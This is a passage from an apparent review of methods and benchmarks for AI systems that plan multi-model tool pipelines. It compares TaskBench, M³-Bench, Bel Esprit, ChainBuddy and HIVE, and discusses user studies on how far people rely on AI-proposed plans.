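Ma and colleagues also accept plans that use approved substitute tools. One of their reference plans classifies an image and then writes text about its subject. The first step could also use an image captioner, an object detector or a model that answers questions about images, so the plan has three acceptable alternatives. Accepting such alternatives raised the accuracy of most models that wrote the whole plan at once by 1 to 5 percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 70.63% to 72.44%.

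The method mostly finds plans that swap one tool for another, so that small gain doesn't prove that good alternatives are rare. The rules for comparing inputs matter much more. Only about 15% of GPT-4's plans counted as correct when every input value had to match the reference exactly, compared with just over 40% when a text input only had to imply the reference text. Exact matching would mark "a child-friendly shark illustration" wrong if the reference were "a picture of a shark for a children's book", though both would work equally well as instructions for an image generator.

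TaskBench probably has the same problem. The figures for each plan length imply that GPT-4 matched about 67% of the reference plans exactly. Yet when Shen and colleagues looked at 50 predictions, they counted only five errors by GPT-4: two wrong connections and three wrong inputs. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so either the 50 requests were unusually easy or many of the plans that didn't match the reference were acceptable. TaskBench ranked the language models much as human evaluators did, but it could do that even if it scored good plans from all of them too low.

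A benchmark can also accept plans that differ from the reference plan. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the language model that grades plans is given a reference plan but told not to count a different route as an error if it is feasible and meets the user's constraints. It marks each plan right or wrong and also grades it from 0 to 1. GPT-5's complete plans averaged 0.91, so many of the quarter that failed were near misses. Its most common fault was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint, which happened in 16.4% of plans. Only 2.3% misused a tool. The drawback of this method is that the score depends on another language model's judgement.

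### M³-Bench: matching calls by similarity

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise between exact matching and a language model's judgement in *M³-Bench*. Their benchmark uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call tools on many servers. The benchmark has 232 tools on 27 servers and covers 28 kinds of task that begin with an image. In one, the model has to identify the products in a photograph of a shop shelf, look up their prices on Amazon and put them in a table.

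Each reference plan starts with an instruction written by a person. One language model carries out the instruction with real tools, and another removes failed and unnecessary calls and merges steps that could run at the same time. People then check the result. The 211 reference plans contain 644 steps and 1,337 calls, or about 6.3 calls per plan.

To score a model, a program writes each call and its inputs as a line of text, which a text encoder turns into a list of numbers. Calls with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then pairs the model's calls with reference calls to the same tool, using each call at most once and making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A call can therefore match a reference call even if its search query is worded differently, but not if it uses a different tool that does the same job.

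For recall and precision, a call counts as correct if it has a match. Other measures check the inputs, the order of the steps, and whether the model wrongly split or merged steps. Four language models also score how well the final answer completes the task. The benchmark drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other two.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Calls per task | Task completion | Overall score |
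|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.264 | 14.77 | 0.671 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.449 | 6.95 | 0.520 | 0.423 |
| Grok 4 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 7.64 | 0.664 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.395 | 0.361 | 6.99 | 0.535 | 0.333 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.480 | 2.73 | 0.412 | 0.205 |

GPT-5 had the best overall score of the 14 models, although almost three quarters of its calls matched nothing in the reference plan. It made more than twice as many calls as the reference plans contain. Some of the unmatched calls were probably retries or useful exploration, which the reference plans leave out by design. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest precision, but mainly because it attempted little.

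Grok 4 matched fewer reference calls than Gemini 2.5 Pro but completed the tasks much better, almost as well as GPT-5. It may have found good plans that differ from the reference plans. The judges could also be biased towards models from their own families, which include GPT, Gemini and Grok. Zhou and colleagues give this kind of favouritism as a reason not to let language models score individual calls.

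GPT-5 scored only 0.290 for the order of its steps. The benchmark multiplies this score by recall, so that a model can't get full marks by ordering just two easy calls correctly. Even with all its matched calls in the right order, GPT-5 would have scored 0.627, so 0.290 doesn't mean that it got 71% of the order wrong.

### Results in 2026

Researchers still use TaskBench, but often with old planners. *GNNVerifier* (2026) tests a program that checks plans written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *Topology-Consistent Task Planning over Cellular Workflow Complexes for LLM-based Agents* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses CodeLlama and Vicuna models from 2023 in its main experiments. It also adds requests with loops, in which the system checks a result and goes back to correct it. The original TaskBench plans never return to an earlier step.

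Chen and colleagues tested newer models on their 233 disaster-response tasks. They counted a plan as correct only if every tool, input and connection matched the reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 73.39% of the plans right when it compared several candidates before choosing one. GPT-5.4's best result was 65.67%. Even Gemini's accuracy fell from nearly perfect on one-step tasks to between 53% and 61% on four-step tasks, depending on the planning method.

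Across all the models and methods, the first error was usually a wrong tool or input. Many of the tools are similar, such as one that detects objects in fog and one that detects them in low light. Strict matching is easier to defend here than in m&m's, because experts checked the plans and similar tools aren't always interchangeable, though the benchmark still allows only one correct plan per task.

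MCP-Atlas, run by Scale AI, scores only the final answer and uses no reference plans. It has 1,000 tasks that people wrote for 220 tools on 36 real servers, and most tasks need three to six tool calls. A language model compares the answer with a list of facts it should contain, and the answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the points. An answer with one of four facts wrong can therefore pass, so Scale AI's "pass rate" is closer to a resolve rate.

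Scores have risen quickly. On Scale AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.1 passed 50.1% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.2% and Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, 88.1%. On December 1, 2026, the website MCP Playground listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 90.7%. Small differences between models mean little, because the leaderboard gives a margin of error of about two points for the best ones. Changes to the test also affect scores. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced the limit on turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 62.3% before these changes, is now listed at 69.8%.

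When only the final answer is scored, any route that works gets credit, but the score can't be used to tell why a task failed, so Scale AI had to sort the failures separately. On average across the models it analysed, the model called no tools in 36.0% of failures and used wrong or missing inputs in 14.2%. In another 25.8%, the model started correctly but stopped before finishing, as the step-by-step planners in m&m's had done.

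## Bel Esprit and ChainBuddy: asking the user before building

The requests in TaskBench and m&m's contain nearly everything a planner needs, because GPT-4 wrote them to fit plans that already existed. Real requests often leave out something important, such as the language of the clip to be dubbed. HuggingGPT starts planning at once, so it has to guess these details. Bel Esprit and ChainBuddy, two assistants from 2024, ask the user questions before they build a pipeline.

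Kim and colleagues developed Bel Esprit at aiXplain, a California company with an online marketplace for AI models. Bel Esprit combines more than 70 kinds of function, such as translation, object detection and voice cloning. It has four parts. Mentalist finds out what the user wants, Builder draws the pipeline, Inspector looks for errors, and Matchmaker fills in the models.

### From a request to a specification

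In the dubbing example, Mentalist first asks what language the video is in, and the user answers English. Mentalist then asks whether the user wants three separate videos. The user wants separate files, but says that dubbed audio tracks are enough. Mentalist sums up the request as one English video as input and three audio tracks as output, and the user confirms this before Builder starts.

The first answer sets the language for the speech recogniser and all three translators. If Builder had assumed English and the clip had been in Portuguese, all four nodes would have been wrong. The second answer means the pipeline doesn't need a step to put the new sound back into the video.

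Mentalist then turns the summary into a specification, a table that lists the type and language of each input and output. Kim and colleagues added this step because Builder often made mistakes when it had only a long description in ordinary words.

Many users also begin by attaching a file, so Mentalist has to match each file to an input. For example, one user wants the voice in star.wav to sound like the voice in moon.wav. Both files are audio, so Mentalist can tell only from the conversation which is the speech and which is the reference voice.

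### Drawing one branch at a time

Builder is a language model whose prompt contains the available functions, the rules for connecting them and a few example pipelines. It can also use nodes that choose between paths or run a short program. For a user who wants articles summarised and summaries expanded, the pipeline counts the words in the text, then summarises it if there are more than 100 and expands it if there are not.

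Large graphs are hard to write correctly in one go, so Builder completes one branch for each output before it starts the next. The first branch of the dubbing pipeline is:

English video → audio extraction → speech recognition → translation into French → French speech synthesis → French audio

The German and Spanish branches each reuse the first three nodes and add their own translator, synthesiser and output. The pipeline has 12 nodes, while three separate chains would have 18 and transcribe the same speech three times.

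### Checking the connections and the meaning

Inspector first checks the graph against fixed rules. For example, connected inputs and outputs must have the same data type, each function must have all its required inputs, and every node must be reachable from an input. A plan that sends the extracted audio directly to a text translator would fail the data type rule.

A program can repair some violations by itself, for example by deleting a duplicate output node. The audio error is harder to repair because the translator might need either a connection to an existing transcript or a new speech recogniser, so Inspector sends the plan back to Builder.

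The rules can't catch a plan that passes the English transcript straight to a French voice. To find this kind of error, Inspector has a language model compare an ordered summary of each branch's steps with the specification. Here the summary shows no translation between the English transcript and the French speech, so the model should report a missing step. Builder then revises the plan, and the cycle repeats until Inspector finds no errors or reaches the maximum number of attempts. Unlike the formal planner in HIVE, a language model can overlook a real error or object to a correct step.

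Matchmaker chooses the models last. It follows any preference the user has mentioned, such as a speech recogniser for medical language, and otherwise uses a default. If no model exists for a step, it can insert a general language model with a suitable prompt, or write a short program. Inspector doesn't check these programs, so a mistake in one may not show up until the pipeline runs.

### How far a pipeline is from its reference

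Kim and colleagues tested Bel Esprit on 441 pairs of requests and reference pipelines. Five aiXplain engineers wrote 82 of them, and at least one other expert reviewed each pipeline. For the rest, the researchers started with machine-made pipelines, as in TaskBench. A language model wrote a clear request for each one and then a more ambiguous version, to imitate real users. People reviewed 500 of these pairs and kept 359.

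One measure was exact match, the share of proposed pipelines with the same nodes, settings and connections as the reference. Nodes that contained a prompt or a program only had to be similar enough in meaning or do the same task.

The other measure, graph edit distance, gives partial credit to plans that are nearly right. It works like the edit distance in TaskBench, but counts changes to edges as well as nodes. Suppose a plan for French dubbing leaves out the translator. To repair it, we add the translator, delete the direct connection from the recogniser to the synthesiser, and add two connections, one into the translator and one out of it. That makes four changes, so the distance is 4.

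Kim and colleagues report the distance as a percentage, where lower is better, but don't explain how they calculate it. If they divide by the total number of nodes and edges in the reference, the faulty French plan would score 4 ÷ 12 = 33%. The same error in the French branch of the three-language pipeline, which has 12 nodes and 14 edges, would score 4 ÷ 26 = 15%.

A plan that works can score worse than that. If Builder gives each language its own speech recogniser, the three dubbed tracks should come out the same but cost more. But turning this plan into the reference takes eight changes, so it scores 31%. Like exact match, graph edit distance measures similarity to one reference pipeline, and Kim and colleagues didn't score the pipelines' output.

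### Most of the gain came from asking

The researchers began with Builder alone and added the other components one by one. The table shows the results for two of the three language models that they tried as Builder:

| Components | GPT-4o, exact match | GPT-4o, edit distance | Llama 3.1 70B, exact match | Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 15.7% | 65.1% | 14.1% | 70.7% |
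| + clarifying questions | 25.1% | 44.4% | 19.0% | 54.4% |
| + specification | 26.0% | 41.4% | 21.1% | 52.7% |
| + one branch at a time | 25.2% | 40.3% | 19.0% | 53.9% |
| + check of connections | 25.6% | 38.3% | 19.4% | 49.8% |
| + check of meaning | 25.2% | 37.0% | 19.4% | 53.9% |

With GPT-4o, the full system matched about 111 of the 441 references, compared with 69 for Builder alone. Clarifying questions accounted for almost all of this gain and for 20.7 points of the 28.1-point drop in edit distance. Llama with clarified requests did better than GPT-4o without them, so knowing what the user wanted mattered more than using the stronger of the two planners.

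The order of the tests slightly favours the questions, because the first component added has the most errors left to fix. The data favour them more, because about 81% of the requests were synthetic ones that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, and each had a definite answer in its reference pipeline. Real requests may be less ambiguous, or ambiguous in ways that a question can't settle.

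The semantic check helped GPT-4o slightly but raised Llama's edit distance by 4.1 points. Kim and colleagues found that the check's reports sometimes led the weaker models to repeat parts of the graph unnecessarily. In the m&m's experiments, planners similarly replaced correct tools when they received automated instructions to fix something else.

In one example of the components working together, a user wanted to translate speech into French and German but didn't name the original language. Builder alone treated the speech as English. After the clarifying questions established that the language could vary, Builder added a step to identify it, but the pipeline also transcribed the speech twice. Building one branch at a time removed the second transcription. The translators still weren't receiving the source language, and Inspector's report led Builder to connect them to the language identifier.

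Errors became more common as requests became more ambiguous and as pipelines grew. The questions helped most with ambiguous requests, though the system still struggled when a user left out essential information about the inputs or outputs. Building by branches helped with large pipelines but made little difference on average.

Most errors were nodes that had to be replaced, often because a setting such as the language was wrong. Builder also left out steps in large pipelines and repeated functions in separate branches. When a function needed several inputs, Builder sometimes left one unconnected. Inspector could easily detect the missing connection, but Builder often couldn't identify which node should supply the data.

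### Who answered the questions

Kim and colleagues don't say who answered Mentalist's questions during the test. A language model probably played the user, because the test required hundreds of conversations and Llama 3.1 70B handled other parts of the evaluation. The researchers had a clear version of each synthetic request. If the simulated user could see that version, it would have answered every question correctly and completely.

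Real users may not know the answer, or may misunderstand the question. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* proposes a harder test, in which a language model plays the user and sometimes gives vague or irrelevant replies. Another language model grades the conversation and checks whether the assistant understood what the user wanted. Until someone tests Bel Esprit this way or with real users, its gain from asking questions is best read as the gain possible when users answer well.

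General-purpose agents often don't ask the user anything. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models from late 2025 a tool for questioning the user and ran each 100 times on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The ideal rate may be below 100%, because an agent can sometimes succeed despite a gap in the request. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. By then, an agent may already have made the mistake that the question could have prevented, such as transcribing a clip in the wrong language.

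More questions aren't always better either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied programming tasks in which a language model questioned a simulated user before another model started work. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because the extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information. Real users would also have to spend time answering the extra questions.

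### ChainBuddy: a first draft of an experiment

Zhang and Arawjo (2025) tested their assistant, ChainBuddy, with real users. It is part of ChainForge, an open-source program in which people compare prompts and language models by connecting boxes on a canvas. The pipelines it builds are small experiments. In one example, a user wants to know whether giving a language model a persona changes its answer to a difficult maths question. ChainBuddy proposes some personas, a maths problem, the prompts, four language models to compare and a short program that looks for the correct answer.

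An early version of ChainBuddy asked one question after another, and users found this slow and stressful. The final version uses a form with up to three questions at a time. Users can answer any of them, continue the conversation or press a button to build the pipeline. One language model handles the conversation, and others then plan the pipeline, write the content of each box and connect the boxes.

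Before the user study, Zhang and Arawjo had ChainBuddy build 27 pipelines without asking any questions. Six experts rated them, two per pipeline, and the average score was 4.09 out of 5. A score of 4 meant the pipeline fitted the request and had only one or two small problems. The experts' ratings agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, although the two ratings were within a point of each other for 22 of the 27 pipelines.

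The most common problem, found in 14 pipelines, was in the part that scores the language models' answers. Some scoring instructions were too vague, and some scoring programs rejected answers because of their format. These errors can make the better prompt look worse, and a user who trusts the scores has no reason to look for them.

### Twelve people with and without help

The user study had 12 participants, ten of them from computer science or engineering. Each did one task with ChainBuddy and one without it, in an order that varied between participants. One task was to set up a pipeline for finding the best prompt to make emails sound more professional, and the other was to set one up for finding the best prompt to turn long paragraphs into short, catchy tweets. Participants had 12 minutes for each task and had already completed a tutorial with a similar solution.

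Participants found the work less mentally and physically demanding with the assistant, and their average confidence was half a point higher on a five-point scale. They didn't finish significantly faster overall. Several said the assistant saved them time, but four conversations with it took close to five minutes or longer.

The experts who had rated the earlier pipelines then rated the participants' work without knowing who had used the assistant, and they gave the assisted pipelines clearly higher ratings. The reported statistic implies that a randomly chosen rating of an assisted pipeline would be higher than one of an unassisted pipeline about 81% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The point of the task was to compare two prompts, but about two thirds of the pipelines that people built alone didn't do this, compared with only one of the 12 built with ChainBuddy.

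The participants didn't seem to notice this difference. They rated their own success about the same with and without help, apart from some effects of task and order, which may be noise in such a small study. Zhang and Arawjo compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate the quality of their own work.

Part of the gap may come from different standards. The experts rated how well a pipeline met the requirements, while participants may have felt successful just for getting an unfamiliar program to work in 12 minutes. But different standards don't easily explain why so many people left out the comparison they had been told to make.

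The finding suggests that participants would have trouble spotting a bad suggestion from ChainBuddy, because someone who doesn't notice a missing comparison in their own pipeline may not notice it in a suggested one. In the one case where ChainBuddy left out the comparison, the participant didn't correct it. But the finding mostly concerns work that people did without the assistant, so it isn't direct evidence that they trusted ChainBuddy too much.

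Seven participants made only small changes to the pipeline that ChainBuddy suggested for their task. This is reasonable if the suggestion is good, and most of these were. But because users may accept suggestions with little change, we can't judge how good the suggestions are from an acceptance rate like the one ComfyUI-Copilot reports. Participants also seemed to check results more when they had the assistant. Half of them ran the scoring step and looked at the results with it, compared with one person without it.

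A suggestion can also narrow what people consider. When the participants later explored their own ideas, two of them copied the structure of the pipeline the assistant had built earlier instead of using the assistant. Zhang and Arawjo mention that ChainBuddy usually tests for gender bias by checking whether a persona's gender affects how well a language model solves a maths problem. The test is legitimate, but a user who sees only this one may not think to look for bias in, say, letters of recommendation.

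### Trust in good plans and bad ones

A larger experiment measured reliance more directly. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant while it carried them out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows the last group, who saw each plan and said whether they trusted it to give a correct result:

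| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting an alarm | correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust was nearly the same for flawed and correct plans, averaging 86% and 87%. Trusting the credit card plan was often justified, because the assistant usually got the right result despite the flaw. The currency plan is better evidence of over-reliance. It put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could do only one thing per step, so it always missed one. The participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, yet 89% trusted the plan.

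Letting people edit the plans raised the success rate for the currency task only from 0% to between 10% and 13%, and it made all three correct plans worse on average. Among people who couldn't intervene during execution, being able to edit the plan lowered the success rate for the alarm task from 95% to 75%. So people who change a suggested pipeline don't necessarily understand it best.

Participants did better when they could react to results. In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each step as it ran, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, which is still low. An itinerary that leaves out Mount Fuji is easier to spot than a plan step that contains two actions.

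The experiment used an old language model and everyday tasks, not chains of AI models. Today's planners make fewer mistakes, but people may check their plans less carefully. A pipeline of unfamiliar models is also probably harder to judge than a plan for setting an alarm.

### Do people know how well they did?

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) discusses two experiments on other tasks, with 246 and 452 people, in which participants scored higher with AI but still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. This bears on the self-ratings in the ChainBuddy study and supports Zhang and Arawjo's concern that doing better work doesn't give people a better sense of its quality.

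*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found the opposite error. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-point test, and every group's predictions were too low on average. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points and those who had used ordinary AI help by 0.53, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. AI use therefore doesn't always make people overconfident. A test question has a clear right answer, though, while a beginner may not know what a good pipeline should contain.

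Expertise seems to affect how people work with an AI's suggestions. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals. The experts more often divided up the task, directed the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its output or checked it only superficially. But ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished. An assistant that makes newcomers study every node may therefore teach them more but leave a task such as dubbing a video unfinished.

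People who can do a task themselves may also lose track of what an AI suggested. *Offloading Score* (2026) measured how much of their work people handed over to AI. One group relied on it heavily and remembered little about the result. Four of the group's seven survey responses came from people who knew how to do the task alone but used the tool out of habit or to save time. In interviews, members of this group said they sometimes hadn't known that certain features were in the finished product.

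One response is to involve the user throughout. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali and Galasso-Carbonnel, 2026) presents a system that helps scientists without AI expertise train their own models. It works in stages and leaves the key decisions to the user. On datasets from business, biology and health, its models were competitive with ones experts had built. Unlike the Bel Esprit evaluation, this one tests the final product, but it doesn't show whether the scientists would have noticed a bad suggestion.

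Most users can make the judgements that Bel Esprit's confirmation step requires. Someone who can't tell whether a graph is correct usually knows what language their video is in and which files they want back. According to aiXplain's product guide, *Develop with Bel Esprit*, users can also ask the assistant to test a finished pipeline on sample data. A French speaker would soon notice that the French voice was reading English words. But if users edit the graph by hand, Bel Esprit stops helping with that pipeline, so they have to find any new mistakes themselves.

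## HIVE: a formal planner with a catalogue of models

Bel Esprit uses language models both to design a pipeline and to check that it does what the user wants. HIVE, which Vyas and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a logical search to order the steps. It also has a catalogue of models that a program can filter by licence, size or test results.

### Actions with preconditions and effects

The search works on problems written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language from 1998 that planning researchers still use. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists the available actions with their preconditions, which must be true before an action can run, and their effects, which the action makes true or false. The problem lists the facts that are true at the start and the goal. Two actions for dubbing could look like this:

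| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| recognise speech | English audio is available | English text is available |
| translate | English text is available | French text is available |

Suppose the user has English audio and wants French text. At the start, only speech recognition can run, because there is no text to translate. Its effect is to produce English text, which translation then turns into French, reaching the goal. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when it runs and the goal is true at the end.

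### From a request to running code

Vyas and colleagues tested HIVE with requests such as one for a summary of a recording and a picture based on the summary. HIVE first uses a language model, GPT-3.5 in the main version, to sort the request into fields such as the instruction, the file's address and any question. The model also rewrites the instruction to include steps that the user only implied.

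The language model then chooses the relevant domains, here audio, summarisation and image generation. It can include extra ones, because leaving out a relevant domain would remove actions that the plan needs. A program merges the chosen domains into one list of actions, and the language model selects the fewest that can complete the task: speech recognition, summarisation and image generation. Fixed rules turn this selection into a PDDL problem, and the search puts the actions in order.

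HIVE's prompt for selecting actions allows at most three actions. Dubbing a video into French takes four if we count extracting the audio, so HIVE would need a different prompt for that task.

Next, HIVE chooses a model for each step. It removes models that don't meet the user's limits and can rank the rest by size or benchmark score. The catalogue stores a short Python function to run each model, and HIVE fills in the function's inputs from the fields of the request. If a model has no stored code, HIVE uses the code of another model for the same task. Vyas and colleagues don't say whether the replacement must also meet the user's limits.

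They report that HIVE respected these limits in 100% of cases, but they tested only three limits, all on a single request to transcribe a recording and find the names in it. When the user allowed only licences that none of the models had, HIVE correctly ran nothing. It picked the smaller of two speech recognisers when asked for the smallest model, and the better one when asked for the best score on a benchmark. HuggingGPT used the same recogniser every time. A filter should be more dependable for rules like these, as long as the catalogue is right.

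### What the search guarantees

If the action descriptions are correct, a valid plan never runs a step before its inputs exist. A complete search also finds a plan whenever one exists. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) points out that a language model planning by itself guarantees neither. If a search tries every possibility without finding a plan, the assistant can tell the user that the available tools can't do the job.

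These guarantees apply to the PDDL problem, which may not match what the user asked for. For example, the dubbing plan without a translator is valid if the domain records that text is available but not its language. Recording the language helps only if the goal also specifies French speech.

Language models used to make many such mistakes when they wrote PDDL themselves. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem descriptions looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 60 problems from the same benchmark, without giving them worked examples. A planner could solve 65% of the final problems from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, but only 27% meant the same as the reference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 100% and 93%.

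On harder problems, which involved time or quantities, GPT-5.5's versions passed all the automatic checks 98% of the time but matched the reference in only 7% of cases. A version can differ from the reference and still be faithful, so the other 93% weren't necessarily wrong. But the checks can't show whether they were faithful, especially as one check was a language model's opinion. In a manual review of 24 outputs, which mostly tested GPT-4.1-mini as the checker, people agreed with the checker's opinion in only 13 cases.

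HIVE makes its language model's task easier by having it choose from lists while rules write the PDDL. This prevents most formal errors, but the model can still choose the wrong actions.

Language models have also become much better at planning itself. Corrêa and colleagues gave several of them 360 new planning problems, some of which needed hundreds of steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. Three actions can be arranged in only six ways, so a current model would hardly need a search to order them. The search still provides its guarantee, and it uses much less computing power. Conventional planners often need only seconds on a single processor core, while the language models run on large clusters.

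### A catalogue built from model cards

HIVE's catalogue is a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "Whisper has the licence Apache 2.0". Vyas and colleagues started with information on more than 600,000 Hugging Face models and kept the 26,806 most popular. They extracted facts from the model cards. If a card cited a research paper, they looked up the paper's benchmark results on the website Papers With Code. A language model turned the code examples on the cards into the functions that HIVE runs.

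HIVE extracts a model's purpose, licence and code from its model card. *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) collected 543,949 Hugging Face models in a study that began in early 2024, and found non-empty cards for only 253,561, or 47%. The rest may work well, but HIVE has no text from which to extract these details. Even a model with a full card may lack a benchmark score if its developers never published a paper.

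Filtering by popularity probably removes many of the models without cards. It also removes many models with cards, since about a third of those had no downloads in the previous month. Like HuggingGPT's shortlist, the filter can exclude a rarely downloaded model that would have done the job best.

*PTMPicker* puts the user's request and the model cards into the same template, compares the parts that describe the model's purpose, and asks a language model whether each candidate meets special requirements such as a licence. For 85 of 100 sampled synthetic requests, its top ten included a suitable model. A language model can interpret a vaguely worded card better than a filter can, but it can also misread one.

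### Testing on 100 requests

Vyas and colleagues wrote a benchmark called MUSE, with 100 requests that each need one, two or three tasks. Each system gets three yes-or-no scores per request. A system passes on task selection if it chose all the right tasks and no others, on order if it connected them properly, and on output if the result fulfils the request. The output score doesn't measure accuracy, so a system that counts five people in a picture of six can still pass.

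| System | Task selection | Order | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| HIVE light | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HuggingGPT | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ControlLLM | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

HIVE light replaces GPT-3.5 with two small models that can run on a local server. It still beat HuggingGPT and ControlLLM, both of which used ChatGPT.

These averages seem to leave out requests that ended in an error. HIVE had six errors at that stage and produced 58 correct outputs from the other 94 requests, which gives 0.62. Out of all 100 requests, HIVE produced 58 correct outputs, HIVE light 51, HuggingGPT 46 and ControlLLM 42. The published counts for HuggingGPT cover only 96 requests, so its total could be slightly higher.

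Most of HIVE's planning lead over HuggingGPT came from task selection, which the language model does before the search begins. The search may explain why HIVE lost only one more point on order, while HuggingGPT lost six. But HIVE light used the same kind of search and lost five, perhaps because several orders can be valid even though only one gives the user the right result. Vyas and colleagues didn't test HIVE without the search, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

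*ControlLLM* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) also uses a search, which makes its low score more surprising. Its graph links tools to the types of data they take and produce. A language model splits the request into subtasks, and a search looks for routes through the graph from the data the user has to the data the user wants. An exhaustive search gave the best plans but visited 3,444 tools on average. The default search visits about 236 because it skips tools that a language model scores low.

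On its developers' test of about 100 instructions, ControlLLM planned correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 59% for HuggingGPT. The 93% score came from a version using a language model that the developers had trained to split requests. With ordinary ChatGPT splitting the requests, the score was 64%, so most of the advantage came from the training and not from the search. Vyas and colleagues think the trained model performs poorly on requests unlike its training examples. The two tests also measured different things, since the 93% covers plans and not their outputs. Still, each system did best on the benchmark its own developers wrote, which is a reason to treat both results with some caution.

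### How scores fell with length

HIVE's output score for single-task requests is 0.79, so the product rule predicts success on 62% of two-task requests (0.79²) and 49% of three-task requests (0.79³).

| System | One task | Two tasks | Predicted | Three tasks | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| HIVE light | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| HuggingGPT | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
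| ControlLLM | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

The rule fits both versions of HIVE well, but HuggingGPT did far worse than predicted. Its scores for two and three tasks both imply a success rate of about 0.67 per task, since 0.67² = 0.45 and 0.67³ = 0.30. Its single-task score is higher than that, so HuggingGPT seems to have had an advantage on single-task requests that it lost on longer ones.

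The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Judging from which fractions round to the published scores, only about 15 requests needed three tasks. HIVE's 0.46 would then be 6 out of 13 after leaving out errors, and HuggingGPT's 0.30 would be 3 out of 10. One more success would have raised either score by 8 to 10 points. The longer requests also aren't extended versions of the short ones, so they may involve harder tasks. Because the output score reflects planning as well as execution, a good fit doesn't show that the component models fail independently.

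### Right answers from rejected plans

On single-task requests, HuggingGPT chose the right task 47% of the time but produced the right output 83% of the time, mainly because it tends to choose too many tasks. If a user asks how many people are in a picture, HuggingGPT might run a captioner as well as an object detector. This scores zero for task selection on MUSE, but ChatGPT can ignore the caption and report the count. ChatGPT could also answer some requests by itself. In eight cases across requests of all lengths, HuggingGPT's planning ended in an error but the output was still right.

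The published counts show how often plans and outputs agreed. Here a plan is right if both the tasks and their order are right, and errors count as failures:

| System | Both right | Only the plan right | Only the output right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 58 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| HuggingGPT | 25 | 18 | 21 | 32 |
| ControlLLM | 33 | 7 | 9 | 51 |

Almost half of HuggingGPT's correct outputs came without a correct plan, so its planning score greatly understates how often it helped the user. HIVE never produced a correct output from a wrong plan, which means its output score could not exceed its plan score. ControlLLM succeeded in 33 of the 40 cases where its plan was correct, about the same rate as HIVE, so its main weakness was planning. HuggingGPT succeeded in only 25 of the 43 cases where its plan was correct.

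Vyas and colleagues argue that HIVE is more trustworthy because, whenever its result is right, its explanation matches what it did. That match matters to someone who has to check or repeat the work. A user who only wants to know how many people are in a picture may prefer HuggingGPT's unnecessary steps to a failure.

A single general model may be the better choice for some requests. Vyas and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which in their setup could read text and images but write only text. It could attempt 51 of the 100 requests and got 43 of those right (84%). They don't report HIVE's score on the same 51, which may have been easier than the rest.

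### Letting the search find the missing steps

In HIVE, the language model has to select every action, and the search then puts those actions in order. In CGAP, the system presented in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), the language model specifies only which results the user wants, and the search finds the steps that lead to them. CGAP automatically turns a list of tools into PDDL, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects.

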